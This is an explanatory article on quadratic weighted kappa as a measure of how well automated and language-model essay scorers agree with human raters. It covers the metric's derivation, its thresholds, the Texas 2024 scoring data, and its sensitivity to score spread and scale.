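# Quadratic weighted kappa as a measure of how well language models score essays

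## How quadratic weighted kappa is calculated

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how closely two sets of ordered scores agree. It equals 1 when the scores match on every item, 0 when they agree no better than randomly paired scores would, and less than 0 when high scores in one set tend to go with low scores in the other. In language technology, it is mainly used for automated essay scoring (AES), in which a computer scores essays, usually with the aim of matching human raters. Teams that build AES systems, including those that use large language models, run them on essays that people have already scored and report the QWK between the two sets of scores.

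The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the general form of quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) in 1968 as a measure of agreement between two human judges. The calculation is the same when the second judge is a program. Researchers disagree about how much a given value proves, partly because QWK depends on the spread of the scores and partly because human scores contain errors. Both disputes involve details of the formula.

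### Percent agreement and correlation

Essay raters usually work on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 6. Suppose a human rater and a machine score the same ten essays on that scale:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The simplest summary is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the two scores are equal. Here it is 60%. Adjacent agreement, the share on which the scores differ by at most one point, is 100%.

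Both figures are easy to read, but a useless system can score high on both. A program that gave every essay a 4 would reach 40% exact agreement and 80% adjacent agreement on these ten. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, trace this objection to a 1960 paper by Cohen, who argued that a raw percentage includes agreement that occurs by chance. The percentages also reflect the size of an error only crudely. Exact agreement treats a one-point error the same as a four-point error, and adjacent agreement ignores one-point errors.

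Pearson's correlation, which measures how nearly two sets of numbers follow a straight line, gives no credit for giving every essay the same score. For the ten essays it is 0.82. However, it ignores any constant gap between the two raters. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, that two annotators can correlate perfectly while one scores systematically higher. That gap can decide whether a student near the pass mark passes. Yannakoudakis and Cummins conclude that correlation is better suited to checking whether a system ranks essays in the right order than whether it gives each essay the right grade.

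### From Cohen's kappa to squared weights

Cohen's original kappa removes chance agreement in one step:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed exact agreement, and $P_e$ is the exact agreement expected if each rater gave the same share of each score but assigned scores without regard to the essay. In the example, the human gives a 3 to 20% of essays and the machine to 30%, so by chance both would give a 3 to 6% of them. By the same calculation, both would give a 4 to 16% and a 5 to 6%. The other scores add nothing, because the machine never gives a 2 or a 6 and neither rater gives a 1. $P_e$ is therefore 0.28, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.44.

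That is a low number for a machine that is never more than a point off, because plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) lets researchers assign a weight to every possible pair of scores, with larger weights for more serious disagreements. In QWK, the weight grows with the square of the distance between the two scores.

The usual computation, which Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, set out before simplifying it, needs three tables. The observed table $O$ counts how many essays received score $i$ from the human and score $j$ from the machine. The chance table $E$ holds the counts to expect if the two were unrelated: the number of times the human gave $i$, times the number of times the machine gave $j$, divided by the number of essays. The third table holds the weights, which on a scale with $\ell$ points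 are

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(\ell-1)^2}$$

On a 1–6 scale a one-point miss therefore weighs 1/25, a two-point miss 4/25, and a miss from one end of the scale to the other weighs 1. Multiplying every count in $O$ by its weight and adding up the products gives the observed disagreement, and doing the same with $E$ gives the chance disagreement. QWK is then

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{chance disagreement}}$$

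The table below gives the observed counts for the ten essays, with the chance counts in brackets. It leaves out the rows and columns for scores that the human or the machine never gave.

| Human score | Machine 3 | Machine 4 | Machine 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (0.3) | 0 (0.4) | 0 (0.3) | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.6) | 0 (0.8) | 0 (0.6) | 2 |
| 4 | 0 (1.2) | 3 (1.6) | 1 (1.2) | 4 |
| 5 | 0 (0.6) | 1 (0.8) | 1 (0.6) | 2 |
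| 6 | 0 (0.3) | 0 (0.4) | 1 (0.3) | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Six essays sit on exact agreement and four are one point apart, so the observed squared disagreement is 4. Chance would put 2.8 essays on exact agreement, 4.6 one point apart, 2.0 two points apart and 0.6 three points apart, for a squared disagreement of 4.6 + 2.0 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 18. QWK is 1 − 4/18 = 0.78. (The same chance counts imply an adjacent agreement of 74% from random pairing alone, which puts the machine's 100% in a less flattering light.)

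This calculation left out the divisor of 25 because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Some authors define the weights as credit for agreement instead. For instance, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, use 1 minus the squared term, so a perfect match has a weight of 1 and the largest possible disagreement has a weight of 0. Both forms give the same kappa.

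Squaring is a convention, though, and other weights give different results. Linear weights count a two-point miss twice as much as a one-point miss, instead of four times as much. The same ten essays give 0.44 without weights, 0.62 with linear weights and 0.78 with squared weights. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, note that this order is common in real data. Their own example, two observers rating one teacher on 35 items, gives 0.61, 0.68 and 0.77. They also report that some methodologists advise against weighted kappas altogether because the weights are arbitrary. Using squared weights also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Vaughn and Justice mention the objection that the difference between a 1 and a 2 on an essay may not be the same as that between a 4 and a 5, but they set it aside.

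### The same number without the tables

Vaughn and Justice showed that QWK can be calculated from the two lists of scores, without the tables. Their result can be written conveniently using means and variances.

The numerator adds up squared distances cell by cell over the observed table. Every essay sits in exactly one cell, so this equals the sum of $(h_k - m_k)^2$ over all essays, where $h_k$ and $m_k$ are the human and machine scores of essay $k$. Dividing the sum by the number of essays $n$ gives the mean squared error (MSE), which is 4/10 = 0.4 in the example.

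The bottom of the fraction takes one more step. The chance table amounts to pairing every human score with every machine score, whichever essays they came from, so the chance term divided by $n$ is the average squared difference over all $n^2$ pairings. Any such difference splits into three parts:

$$h - m = (h - \bar h) - (m - \bar m) + (\bar h - \bar m)$$

Square this and average over all the pairings. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a mean average to zero and, with every human score meeting every machine score, the product of the two deviations averages to zero as well. What remains is the variance of the human scores, the variance of the machine scores and the squared difference of their means. Hence

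$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

with both variances divided by $n$. In the example both means are 4.0, the human variance is 1.2 and the machine variance 0.6, so QWK is 1 − 0.4/1.8 = 0.78, as before.

The denominator is the expected MSE if someone shuffled the machine's scores at random among the essays. QWK is the proportion by which the machine's actual MSE falls below this expected MSE. The program that gives every essay a 4 has a QWK of exactly 0, because shuffling identical scores changes nothing. If both raters give the same single score to every essay, the denominator is zero and QWK is undefined. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a web platform for grading by several people, reports the coefficient as not available in that case. When scores bunch together less completely, the denominator shrinks but stays above zero, which is the starting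 point of the argument over skewed score distributions.

The identity also shows that QWK is symmetric. Swapping the human and machine scores does not change its value, so the formula does not treat the human score as the correct one.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

MSE splits in the same way as the chance term, except that the pairs are now the real ones, so the product of the deviations no longer averages to zero. It averages to the covariance $s_{hm}$, which is 0.7 in the example:

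$$\text{MSE} = s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2 - 2s_{hm}$$

Putting this into the identity and writing the covariance as the correlation $r$ times the two standard deviations gives

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2} = r \times \frac{2 s_h s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

This is the concordance correlation coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) to test how well one set of measurements reproduces another. The second factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread. QWK is therefore the correlation with a penalty for scoring too high or too low overall, or for using too much or too little of the scale. For the ten essays, the second factor is 0.943, and it is below 1 only because the machine's scores have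 a narrower spread. The correlation to three decimals is 0.825, so QWK is 0.825 × 0.943 = 0.778.

QWK and its concordance form are equal whenever both are computed from the same scores, because the derivation does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of scale points. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses the concordance form to estimate how high a QWK noisy human scores allow, but presents it as an approximation. In 100 simulated trials on a 0–10 scale, Uto found an average gap of 0.005 between the two coefficients, and left open whether the gap might widen with highly skewed scores, floor and ceiling effects or very coarse scales. The gap must come from the computation, and rounding is a likely source. The simulated target was a rounded average of two raters' scores, and the coefficients differ if one uses the averages before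 rounding and the other uses them after.

Rounding also matters outside simulations. Many scoring models produce decimals such as 4.37, which must be rounded for the QWK tables but can be used directly in Lin's concordance coefficient. Uto tested models on real essays and rounded the predictions and target scores to the valid scale before computing QWK. Rounding alone can make QWK differ slightly from a concordance coefficient computed on the unrounded scores.

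Most statistical software divides by $n - 1$ when computing variances, so de Raadt and colleagues give the formula with an extra factor of $n/(n-1)$ on the squared difference of means. Leaving the factor out makes no difference when the means are equal and very little when there are thousands of essays, but with ten essays it can change the second decimal place of kappa.

### A shifted machine and a stretched one

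To illustrate the penalty, we can lower each of the machine's scores by one point, which gives 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4, 4. The correlation stays at 0.82 because the order of the scores and the gaps between them don't change. Exact agreement falls from 60% to 20% and adjacent agreement from 100% to 80%. The MSE rises from 0.4 to 1.4, the denominator rises from 1.8 to 2.8 because the means now differ by a point, and QWK falls from 0.78 to 0.50. This puts the machine below 0.70, a common threshold for accepting a scoring system, even though it ranks the essays as well as before. Whether the drop is fair depends on how the scores are used. A testing agency can correct the shift by adding a point to every score, but a student who receives the raw score is scored a point too low.

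Differences in spread have a less obvious effect. A linear model predicts a score as a weighted sum of measured features of the essay. Vaughn and Justice found that the linear model with the highest QWK on the data used to fit it is the ordinary least-squares model, which has the smallest MSE, with every weight multiplied by 1 divided by the best attainable QWK. This factor is greater than 1 unless the fit is perfect, so it stretches the predictions away from their mean. Least-squares predictions cluster nearer the mean than human scores do, and the stretching gives them the same spread as the human scores. The penalty then disappears, and QWK equals the correlation.

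The same thing happens with the ten essays. Stretching the original machine scores around their mean of 4 by a factor of 1.41, so that a 5 becomes 5.41 and a 3 becomes 2.59, makes the machine's variance match the human's. The coefficient rises from 0.78 to 0.82, while the MSE gets slightly worse, from 0.40 to 0.42. (Strictly, the 0.82 is a value of Lin's coefficient, because the stretched scores are not whole numbers and rounding them would undo the change.) A system tuned for QWK can therefore have a higher QWK than one tuned for the smallest error, even though its scores are further from the human's on average.

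## The case for quadratic weighted kappa as the standard

Defenders of QWK as the standard for essay scoring value the penalties in its formula. They want a measure that drops when a machine makes large errors, gives scores unrelated to the essays, or grades too harshly. Exact agreement, adjacent agreement and correlation each miss at least one of these faults. Defenders can also cite a 1973 result that connects squared weights with reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between essays rather than rater error.

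### Faults that other measures miss

Squaring makes large misses lower QWK much more than small ones. Suppose a second machine scores the ten essays from the previous section and matches the human on nine, but gives a 6 to the weakest essay, which the human scored 2. Its exact agreement is 90%, against 60% for the first machine, but its QWK is only 0.33, against 0.78. This is because one miss of four points adds as much squared disagreement as sixteen misses of one point. If the second machine had given that essay a 4, its QWK would have been 0.80, about the same as that of the first machine, which missed four essays by a point each.

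Testing programs treat their own raters similarly. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, two people read every essay that goes to human scoring. An expert steps in only if the two readers' scores on the same part of the rubric differ by more than a point.

The Texas data also show how high exact agreement can be for a program that ignores the response. On a one-point eighth-grade question, human scores averaged 0.65, so a program that gave every student the point would have matched the human score 65% of the time. On a two-point fourth-grade question, two human raters matched each other only 68% of the time. Their QWK was 0.68, while a program that gave every student the same score would have a QWK of 0. Random scoring would also give about 0.

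The penalty for harsh or lenient scoring matters most when a machine's scores replace human ratings and nothing else about the test changes. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the nonprofit that runs the TOEFL and GRE, calls for very high agreement in that case, and possibly a similar mean and variance, in its *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that the scale of the machine's scores is unimportant when a statistical model or a later equating step sets the final scale, so a constant shift does no harm in those designs.

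The penalty is also mild unless the shift is large. If the human and machine scores have the same spread and their means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, the formula from the previous section reduces to

$$\text{QWK} = r \times \frac{2}{2 + \delta^2}$$

Scoring half a standard deviation too leniently lowers a machine's QWK by 11%, but scoring 0.15 standard deviations too leniently lowers it by only about 1%. Testing companies that use QWK therefore also compare the machine and human mean scores directly.

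### The link to the intraclass correlation

Squared weights are better justified than most other weights used in weighted kappa, although Warrens, a co-author of the 2021 comparison of reliability coefficients, describes the weights as arbitrary in general. In 1973 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss and Cohen published *The equivalence of weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient as measures of reliability*, which tied QWK to a statistic that researchers already used to measure reliability.

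The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from the things rated. It starts by splitting the total variation into parts. In the ten-essay example, the twenty scores have an overall mean of 4, and their squared distances from it add up to 18. Differences between the essays' average scores account for 16 of the 18. Differences between the two raters' means account for 0, since both means are 4, and the remaining 2 is disagreement on individual essays. If $S$ stands for each of these sums of squares, then

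$$\text{QWK} = \frac{S_{\text{essays}} - S_{\text{rest}}}{S_{\text{essays}} + S_{\text{rest}} + 2S_{\text{raters}}} = \frac{16 - 2}{16 + 2 + 0} = 0.78$$

For the machine that scored every essay a point lower, $S_{\text{raters}}$ rises to 5 and the other two sums stay the same. QWK is then 14/28, or 0.50, as before, so it counts a systematic difference between raters as error.

The usual formula for this intraclass correlation adjusts for the number of essays, and for these ten it gives 0.80 instead of 0.78. The gap shrinks as the sample grows, and with 1,000 essays in the same pattern, the two coefficients first differ in the fourth decimal place.

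Warrens cites the intraclass result as support for squared weights and notes that linear weights had lacked a similar interpretation. This helps explain why reliability researchers were comfortable with QWK. The interpretation suits two human raters better than a human and a machine, because it treats the two sets of scores as interchangeable measurements with independent errors. A program can make the same mistake on every essay of a certain kind, such as overrating long ones, and human raters may share some of its biases.

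### How essay scoring adopted it

Agreement with human raters was the main test of essay-scoring engines before QWK became the usual way to measure it. In *An Evaluation of the IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, Rudner, Garcia and Welch studied a commercial engine for the GMAT, the business school admission test. They called agreement with human raters the prime measure of the engine's performance once it went into use in 2006.

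ETS was already using QWK. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) reviews a 2003 study that found an average QWK of 0.73 between human scores and those of c-rater, ETS's engine for short answers, on mathematics and reading questions. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) reports weighted kappas, correlations and standardized differences in means for ETS's essay engine on the exam's two writing tasks.

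Two events in 2012 spread the practice beyond ETS. One was the publication of *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, a paper by three ETS researchers, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, that gave testing programs a set of guidelines. Agreement with human scores was one of five kinds of evidence in the framework. The others were how well the engine fits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether its results carry over to other tasks and test forms, and how it affects test takers and subgroups. Later reports most often cite the agreement criteria, which were numerical and easy to apply.

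The other event was the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which the Hewlett Foundation sponsored. One part compared eight commercial scoring systems on five measures. The second part was an open contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. The contest needed a single number to rank entries, and it used QWK. Its eight sets of student writing had very different scales, from 0–3 to 0–60, so an average error in points would have meant something different in each set. QWK has no units, so organizers can average it across sets. The essays stayed public afterward, so any researcher could train a system on them and report a comparable number.

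The comparison of commercial systems was widely publicized for claiming that machines scored essays as accurately as people. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that neither the data nor the analysis supported this claim. Half of the writing samples were single-paragraph responses rather than essays, and the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure. A high QWK on such data shows that a machine reproduced the raters' scores, but it doesn't show what those scores measured.

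### The Williamson rules

Three numerical rules from the framework became common practice in testing:

- The QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the human–human QWK, the agreement between two human raters on the same task.
- The standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the machine's and the human's average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction.

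The first rule sets a minimum, and the second compares the machine with people. If two raters reach 0.85 and the machine reaches 0.74, the machine passes the first rule but fails the second. If the raters reach 0.72 and the machine 0.68, it fails the first but passes the second. The third rule catches small shifts that barely affect QWK. According to ETS, programs also apply a similar limit, usually 0.10 or 0.15, to the average scores of each subgroup of students.

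Casabianca and colleagues explain the choice of 0.70 by saying that, at that level, roughly half of the variance in scores comes from the scoring model and the rest from error. The half comes from squaring 0.70, which gives 0.49. A squared correlation is the share of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. This applies to the correlation and not to QWK. But QWK is never higher than the correlation, so a QWK of 0.70 means that the correlation is at least 0.70 and that a straight-line prediction accounts for at least 49% of the variance.

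The guarantee does not hold in reverse. The machine that marked every essay one point too low fails the 0.70 rule, even though its scores account for 68% of the variance in the human scores. If QWK is read as an intraclass correlation, it is already a share of variance and needs no squaring, so a QWK of 0.70 means that 70% of the variance in the ratings comes from differences between the essays. Both the 70% and the 49% can be right for the same data, because the 49% describes how well one rater's scores predict the other's.

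Neither figure justifies a testing program's accepting 0.70 and rejecting 0.65. The threshold looks less demanding when expressed as a typical scoring error. If the machine and human scores have the same mean and spread, a QWK of 0.70 corresponds to a typical (root mean squared) error of 0.77 standard deviations. Giving every essay the average score would produce an error of 1 standard deviation. A machine that barely passes therefore reduces the error by less than a quarter, although some of the remaining error comes from the human rater.

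Liu and colleagues call the choice of threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary". ETS, where the rules originated, now rejects any "one-size-fits-all" threshold. It recommends stricter values for high-stakes tests and for tests where the machine's score makes up much of the result, and somewhat lower ones for questions with very short scales, where QWK tends to be lower. It also describes thresholds as checkpoints in a wider judgment about validity and fairness, and says they should not be the sole basis for deciding whether to use an engine.

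### The Landis and Koch labels

Research papers often attach a word to a kappa value, and the words usually come from a 1977 paper by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Their bands are:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing one example. The labels aren't based on essays or on what happens to a student whose score is wrong. They also stay the same whatever weights are used, so the scores of the ten essays show "moderate" agreement by plain kappa (0.44) and "substantial" agreement by QWK (0.78). A system with a QWK of 0.65 has "substantial" agreement with human raters but fails the 0.70 rule.

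The labels do offer finer distinctions than a single cutoff, which can be useful when little depends on the scores. Liu and colleagues chose them for that reason when they tested c-rater on four middle-school science questions with five-level rubrics. They used a version that renames the top two bands "good" and "very good". By those labels, c-rater had moderate to good agreement with human raters, but Liu and colleagues still concluded that c-rater, as then designed, could not replace people.

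### Texas in 2024

The Texas tests show how the Williamson rules work at scale. In spring 2024 the state scored about 9.7 million written responses with an engine from Cambium Assessment, and about 72% of them received a score from the engine alone. Human raters scored the rest: a random sample of about 10%, responses the engine flagged as unusual, and those on which it had low confidence. The human scores were final.

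Each essay received one score for ideas and another for conventions such as grammar and spelling. A single rater gave 0–3 for ideas and 0–2 for conventions, and the reported score was the sum of two raters' scores, or twice an expert's. The engine predicted these sums. The state required a QWK of at least 0.70 and a standardized mean difference within 0.15, and all sixteen essay scores (two in each of eight grades) met both requirements. QWK in the random sample ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. These are the results for three of the grades:

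| Essay score | Same score | Two or more points apart | Engine–human QWK, reported score | Human–human QWK, single raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, conventions | 54.4% | 8.7% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Grade 4, ideas | 49.3% | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Grade 6, conventions | 56.1% | 11.5% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Grade 6, ideas | 52.4% | 12.9% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Grade 9, conventions | 61.1% | 7.0% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
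| Grade 9, ideas | 59.0% | 7.0% | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The engine's QWK was well above the 0.70 threshold, but its scores matched the human raters' only about half the time. Defenders of QWK would point out that most of the mismatches were by one point on a five- or seven-point scale. For about one essay in ten, though, the gap was two points or more.

The state could not apply the second rule, on the drop from human–human agreement, to the reported scores, because each one took two raters to produce and there was no second human score to compare it with. The last column of the table allows a rough substitute. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the sum of two equally good ratings as $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one. For ideas in grade 4, an $r$ of 0.73 gives 0.84, and the engine reached 0.87. For ideas in grade 9, an $r$ of 0.84 gives 0.91, and the engine reached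 0.92. The engine agreed with a pair of human raters about as well as a second pair probably would have. The comparison slightly favors the engine, because experts had already replaced the scores of pairs who disagreed widely.

The Texas Education Agency applied the second rule to the single-rater scores, and the results show how much the rule's outcome depends on the human baseline. The engine combined two models, each trained to predict one of the two raters. In grade 4, the first model had a QWK of 0.67 for conventions on both a small held-out sample and the full random sample. On the held-out sample, the human–human QWK was 0.76, so the model barely passed, falling 0.09 short. On the full sample, the human–human QWK was 0.67, and the shortfall nearly disappeared. The agency explains that the retraining data consisted mainly of responses on which the two raters had agreed, which made human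 agreement look higher than it was.

QWK and exact agreement could also lead to different verdicts. On one tenth-grade short-answer question in the held-out sample, two people gave the same score 84.1% of the time, and the engine matched the human score 77.0% of the time. That gap exceeded the state's limit of 5.25 percentage points for exact agreement, but the drop in QWK was 0.06, within the limit for QWK. On the full random sample, the question passed both tests.

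These figures exclude responses that the engine or the raters had marked as unscorable. The engine gave an automatic zero, with no human check, to the 4.7% of essays with fewer than nine words and the 3.9% that mostly copied the passage or the question. The framework's guidelines are also meant for automated scoring that complements human scoring. Texas kept human raters in the process, but about 70% of essays never reached one.

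### Why the field keeps it

A shared metric lets researchers compare systems they cannot run themselves. A team with a new model can report its QWK on the ASAP essays and compare it with more than a decade of published results. They can also compare it with the human–human QWK on the same essays, which gives the claim that a machine scores "as well as a person" a definite meaning that others can check. Even Doewes and colleagues, whose paper questions whether QWK deserves its place, observe that most researchers accept agreement with human scores as the benchmark for accuracy.

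The same advantages make QWK hard to replace. Results reported only in another statistic cannot be added to existing tables, so researchers have a reason to report QWK whatever they think of it. Alternatives also lack accepted thresholds. ETS researchers have proposed PRMSE, which estimates how well a machine predicts the average score that many raters would give. Casabianca and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was still no widely accepted threshold for an acceptable PRMSE, and that estimating it requires some responses with at least two human scores.

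Contracts can have a similar effect. ETS notes that a client may set the thresholds, and that a testing program may have to keep its historical ones. None of this is evidence that QWK measures scoring quality well. ETS advises programs that inherit a threshold to check what results it has produced, since a value that suited an earlier test may be too strict or too lenient for a new one.

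## The case that it depends on the score distribution and the scale

A QWK threshold can be too strict for one test and too lenient for another because QWK measures errors against the spread of the scores. If most essays get the same score, a one-point miss lowers QWK far more than it does when scores are spread across the scale. Critics see this dependence on spread as a fault in a measure of agreement, and they also object that QWK changes with the number of points on the scale, rounding and the mix of essays in the sample.

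### Ten essays with almost the same score

Suppose a human and a machine score another ten essays on the 1–6 scale:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Machine | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

As in the first example, the machine matches the human on six essays and misses the other four by one point. Exact agreement is again 60%, adjacent agreement is 100% and the MSE is 0.4, but QWK is 0 instead of 0.78.

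The two kappas differ because the denominators in the variance identity differ. In the first example the human and machine variances were 1.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8. Here each variance is only 0.2 and the means are equal, so the denominator is 0.4, the same as the MSE, and kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.4 = 0. Randomly shuffling the machine's scores among the essays would, on average, give the same MSE.

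Statisticians call this the prevalence effect: a kappa coefficient changes when scores bunch on one value, although the rate of agreement stays the same. Its size is easy to work out when the two sets of scores have the same mean and the same variance $s^2$, because then

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{2s^2}$$

An MSE of 0.4 gives a QWK of 0.83 if the standard deviation of the scores is 1.1 points, 0.70 if it is 0.82 and 0 if it is 0.45. A machine could therefore meet the 0.70 threshold in a district with a wide range of writers and miss it in a selective school, even if its errors were the same size in both.

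Defenders of QWK can reply that 0 is the right value for this machine. The human rated one essay weak and another strong, and the machine gave both a 4. It gave a 5 and a 3 to two essays that the human found ordinary. A program that gave every essay a 4 would do better on both simple measures, with 80% exact agreement and an MSE of 0.2. Even Yannakoudakis and Cummins, who recommend against kappa, want a metric that penalizes a system for always giving the most common score.

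The reply is convincing about the machine's ability to tell these essays apart, but it is less relevant to the students, who would hardly care that the essays were similar. Each student gets a score within a point of the human's, just as in the first example.

Real essay scores can bunch in this way. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Experienced assessors had scored them on nine criteria, each on a 10-point scale. The three assessors who did most of the scoring had standard deviations mostly close to one point, and QWK between pairs of them was 0.25, 0.30 and 0.41 over all criteria. Because the scores clustered around the mean, Wang and colleagues also reported adjacent agreement.

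But bunching does not explain all of those low values. For content and clarity of ideas, two of the assessors had means of 7.7 and 7.1, standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.8, and a QWK of 0.11. By the variance identity, these figures imply that the two typically differed by about 1.4 points on the same essay, a large disagreement that exceeds the standard deviation of either.

### Simulations with a fixed error

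Yannakoudakis and Cummins tested the prevalence effect by simulation. They generated 5,000 human scores on a five-point scale, using a normal distribution centered on the middle score, and varied its spread from run to run. To imitate a scoring system, they picked a quarter of the scores at random and moved each by two points. Exact agreement was therefore always 75%, and the average error was always half a point. Kappa changed a great deal with the spread all the same. (The Brennan–Prediger coefficient, whose chance correction does not depend on the scores, stayed at 0.75.)

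In a simplified version of the simulation, moving a quarter of the scores at each level by two points produces a QWK of 0.74 if the human gives each of the five scores equally often. The same errors produce a QWK of 0.33 if half the essays get a 3 and the rest divide evenly between 2 and 4.

They also tested a real scoring system on exam scripts that examiners had scored from 1 to 40, converting the scores to pass or fail at each possible pass mark. When nearly every script passed or nearly every script failed, kappa dropped well below the percentage of matching decisions. But the percentage is a poor standard at those extremes, since a program that always gives the more common result will match the examiner almost every time.

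In their second simulation, Yannakoudakis and Cummins fixed the human scores, with a standard deviation of one point on a 10-point scale, and varied the machine's. They drew some of the machine's scores, the errors, from a distribution with a different center, and moved that center from one end of the scale to the other while keeping the average error at one point. They wanted a metric to be highest for the machine whose scores were distributed like the human's, but QWK and linearly weighted kappa were both higher for machines whose scores were distributed differently. They warned that a model trained to maximize kappa could learn to use the scale differently from human raters.

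The variance identity explains the result. The last two terms of its denominator, the machine's variance and the squared difference of the means, add up to the average squared distance of the machine's scores from the human mean:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_h^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (m_k - \bar h)^2}$$

With the human scores and the MSE fixed, QWK therefore rises as the machine's scores move away from the human average. Both a constant shift and a wider spread have this effect. Two machines that score the ten essays from the first example show how far it can go:

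| | Scores | Exact agreement | MSE | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 3 3 4 4 4 4 5 5 6 | | | | |
| Harsh machine | 1 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 5 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Erratic machine | 3 2 5 4 4 4 4 3 5 6 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The harsh machine passes the 0.70 rule without ever giving the same score as the human. The erratic machine fails it, although it matches the human on six essays and uses each score exactly as often as the human does.

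This result makes sense given where each machine's errors come from. All of the harsh machine's error is a constant shift, which adding a point to every score would remove. The erratic machine has no shift, so all of its error comes from putting essays in the wrong order. A machine whose scores are shifted or too widely spread must correlate better with the human scores than a machine with the same MSE and the human's mean and spread, and so gets a higher QWK.

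When correlation is equal, the preference reverses, because any mismatch in mean or spread lowers QWK. If the erratic machine also scored every essay a point too low, its correlation would stay at 0.58 but its QWK would drop to 0.41. Shifting an existing model's output this way adds to its error without changing its correlation, so a developer training for QWK has no reason to do it. Vaughn and Justice's result for linear models is consistent with this, as maximizing QWK stretched the predictions until their spread matched that of the human scores.

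Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, proved that a model can have both a lower MSE and a lower Lin's coefficient than another, and that any given MSE is compatible with a range of coefficients. QWK and average error can therefore rank scoring systems differently, even on the same essays.

### Where the agreements fall on the scale

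QWK can also stay the same when raters agree more often. Warrens (2012) proved this in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* for scales with an odd number of points on which one rater gives the lowest and highest scores equally often, the second-lowest and second-highest equally often, and so on. In that case, QWK does not depend on how many times the raters agree on the middle score. In one example on a three-point scale, adding agreements on the middle score raises exact agreement from 45% to 68% and then to 84%, while QWK stays at 0.50.

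This follows from the rewritten identity. An essay that both raters place exactly on the human average adds nothing to the squared error or to the squared distances from that average, so the ratio stays the same. If we added 990 essays that both the human and the machine scored 4 to the ten bunched essays, exact agreement would be 99.6% and QWK would still be 0.

Doewes and colleagues give a similar case, in which two raters score 1,000 essays and both give a 9 to all but five. They report 99.8% agreement and a QWK of 0.488, but the printed scores contain four disagreements, so the agreement is 99.6%. The raters matched on one of the five essays and differed by one, two, three and three points on the others. On those five alone, QWK would be −0.42. Including the other 995 raises it to about 0.49 because both raters scored the five lower, as a group, than the rest. If the purpose of the test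 is to find and grade weak essays, the 99.6% agreement is more misleading than the QWK.

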